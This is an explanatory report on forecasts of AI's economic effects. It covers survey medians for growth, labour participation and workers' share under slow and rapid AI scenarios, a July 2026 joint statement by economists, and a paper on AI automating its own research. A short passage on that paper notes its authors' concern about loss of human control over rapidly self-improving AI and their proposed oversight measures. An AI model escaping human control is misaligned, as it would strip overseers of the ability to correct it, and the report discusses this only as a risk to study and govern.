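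Respondents first judged how likely each of three descriptions was to best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The descriptions covered what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but did not specify how widely firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

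Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected US output to grow by only 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, and by 3.5 percent a year from 2045 to 2049. Their overall forecast, which allowed for all three scenarios, was 2.5 percent for both periods. The table shows their median forecasts for other measures.

| | 2030, slow AI | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, slow AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
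| Adults working or looking for work | 61.5% | about 59% | 59.2% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| Income of the median household, after inflation | $83,000 | $87,000 | $92,000 | $100,000 |

Unemployment rises little because it counts only people looking for work. Most of the loss appears in the first row, as people leave the labour force. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in participation from today's 62 percent, or about 10 million jobs. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of US wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023.

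These medians describe a large transfer rather than a destruction of value. They imply US output of $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. At 45 percent of output, workers would receive $24.6 trillion. In the overall forecast, at 50 percent, they would receive $21.9 trillion. Workers as a group would therefore earn about 13 percent more with rapid AI, although fewer people would be working. (Medians from separate questions don't always fit together, so this is only a rough check.)

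Economists also gave a low estimate of growth, with a one-in-ten chance that actual growth would be lower. For 2025 to 2029, the median low estimate was 1.0 percent a year overall and 1.2 percent in the rapid scenario, so the typical economist did not think rapid AI progress would make weak growth more likely. But these estimates were for average growth over five years, which can look normal even if output crashes in one of them. If output fell by 5 percent in one year and grew by 5.5 percent in each of the other four, the average would still be 3.3 percent.

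The low estimates for labour force participation were much worse. The economists' range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 under rapid AI progress extends down to 45.5 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026). At that level, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

Economists said they forecast modest growth mainly because firms had taken a long time to benefit from electricity, cars and computers. They also mentioned shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and trade wars. The survey displayed past data prominently, which may have kept some answers close to historical rates. Few of the economists seem to have expected anything like the collapse in wages that is possible in Korinek and Suh's models.

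Other forecasts of job losses vary widely. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, with more than three years left in his forecast period.

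### Two joint statements

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They write that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and "could" transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They add that this could bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. Their only unconditional claim is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and steer AI towards complementing people.

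The signatories give no probabilities, propose no specific policy and don't predict that output will fall, so people with very different expectations could sign. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu as a signatory, although he has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to near-term productivity growth. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) also lists Krugman, who sees little reason to expect a recession caused by AI. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days.

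Some signatories work for AI companies. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, is at Anthropic while on leave from his university. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) also names Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Clark and Korinek also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a 22-author paper published on 28 September. It considers what might follow if AI took over AI research. According to GovAI's summary, which has the same title, the paper's main claim is that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper cites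 tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do months-long research projects.

The AI pioneers warning of an "intelligence explosion" don't claim that one will happen. They accept that limited compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it (Olson, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, 2026). The economy is a small part of their argument. They list widespread disruption of the job market, along with pandemics and cyberattacks, as dangers of AI that improves faster than society can adapt (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). The other two main risks they name are a loss of human control and a concentration of power. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and be able to slow or stop an acceleration.

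Besides Clark and Korinek, the authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Dawn Song is listed as a Berkeley professor but is also a vice president at Meta. All wrote in a personal capacity. Company scientists have a commercial reason to describe AI as powerful, but they have also seen results that outsiders have not, and the rules they ask for could slow their own employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are also authors, and neither works for an AI company.

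### Agreement on speed, disagreement on value

In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters almost agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, but they disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent most such events. The experts who expected extreme change did not necessarily expect a loss, because a doubling of energy use would suggest an enormous boom, while a halving would suggest a collapse.

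In the economists' survey, AI experts and economists who imagined the same rapid AI progress disagreed about its effects. The AI experts expected AI to create more value, but less of it to reach ordinary households. They forecast growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent. They also expected the median household to earn $95,000, $5,000 less than the economists expected, and workers to receive only 40 percent of output.

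Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over what a given level of AI would do accounts for 16 percent of the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement over how likely each level is accounts for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. Economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so two economists who gave that scenario a 10 and a 20 percent chance would differ by only 0.1 points in their overall forecasts. Their forecasts for growth within the rapid scenario varied more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

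Tom Cunningham, another organiser of the July statement, argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. That may be true of the wider debate, which includes people who expect an intelligence explosion. The survey's rapid scenario covers both AI that only just surpasses people and AI that is far beyond them, so some disagreement about AI could look like disagreement about economics.

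People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can also expect similar economic outcomes. In February 2026, members of FRI's regular panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds than respondents to the economists' survey had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. Lambert doubts that self-improving AI will cause a take-off, but he expects destabilising changes within a few years, as do many people who think a take-off is close.
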